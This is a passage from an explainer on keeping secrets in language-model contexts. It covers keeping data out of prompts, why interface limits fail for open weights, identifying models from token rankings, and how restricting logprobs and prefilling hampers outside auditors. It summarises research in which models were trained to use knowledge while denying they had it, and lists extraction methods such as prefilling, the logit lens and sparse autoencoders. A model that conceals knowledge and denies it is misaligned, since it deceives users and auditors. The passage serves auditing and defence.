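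The most dependable control is to keep the secret out of the context. The hospital's software can check a user's permission before it retrieves the record, and can compare a password itself instead of giving it to the model. If the model doesn't need the patient's name to write a letter, it can write a placeholder that ordinary software replaces afterwards. Neither the logprobs nor the text can then reveal the name, unless other details in the context point to it.

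This approach also has drawbacks. A model can't summarise a record it hasn't received, and removing details may make its answers less accurate. Nor does this approach protect information the model learned in training.

### What the limits cost outsiders

Interface limits don't protect open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model can read every score, choose any token and remove any decoding rule. With DOMBA, they could also query the two models separately. Only the choice of training data and changes to the weights can protect memorised or supposedly deleted text in open weights. A hidden prompt on someone else's server still can't be read directly.

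The limits also affect people who audit closed models. OpenAI's interface returns logprobs only for tokens that the model outputs, so an auditor can't submit a passage from a private document and calculate its probability directly, which is the quickest way to estimate how often a model would reproduce it. The provider can do this internally, but outsiders have to sample outputs or rely on the provider's results. Morris and colleagues also argue that hiding prompts makes language models harder to scrutinise and regulate.

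Token probabilities can also help identify a model. Finlayson and colleagues describe a case in which someone publishes weights and claims they were leaked from a private model. If the private model's interface returns long enough token rankings, an outsider can test whether the published weights could have produced them. A single ranking that the weights could not have produced proves that they are not from the model behind the interface.

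But a list of 20 is too short for this. Finlayson and colleagues needed the top 2,481 tokens of the ranking they tested to tell the base version of Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version. A ranking of that length would still be too short for an attacker to steal the output layer, but it would show that "Maria" ranks third.

The signals that expose a secret to an attacker can also help an auditor find what a model conceals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One family wrote answers suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. The researchers gave an AI auditor the results of various extraction methods and measured how often it guessed the secret.

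Prefilling was the most successful method overall. It doesn't require access to the model's internal state, but it does require an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's answer. Methods that read the internal state also helped, including the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token scores, and sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into features that people can often interpret. The researchers had planted the secrets through extra training, so knowledge that a model acquires in other ways may be harder or easier to find.

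Blocking prefilling, as Gemini 3.6 Flash does, therefore also denies outside auditors one of their best methods. A provider could avoid much of this conflict by letting selected auditors prefill answers and see full probabilities, while the public gets only text. Auditors would then depend on the provider's permission and would need some way to confirm that they were testing the same model the public uses.
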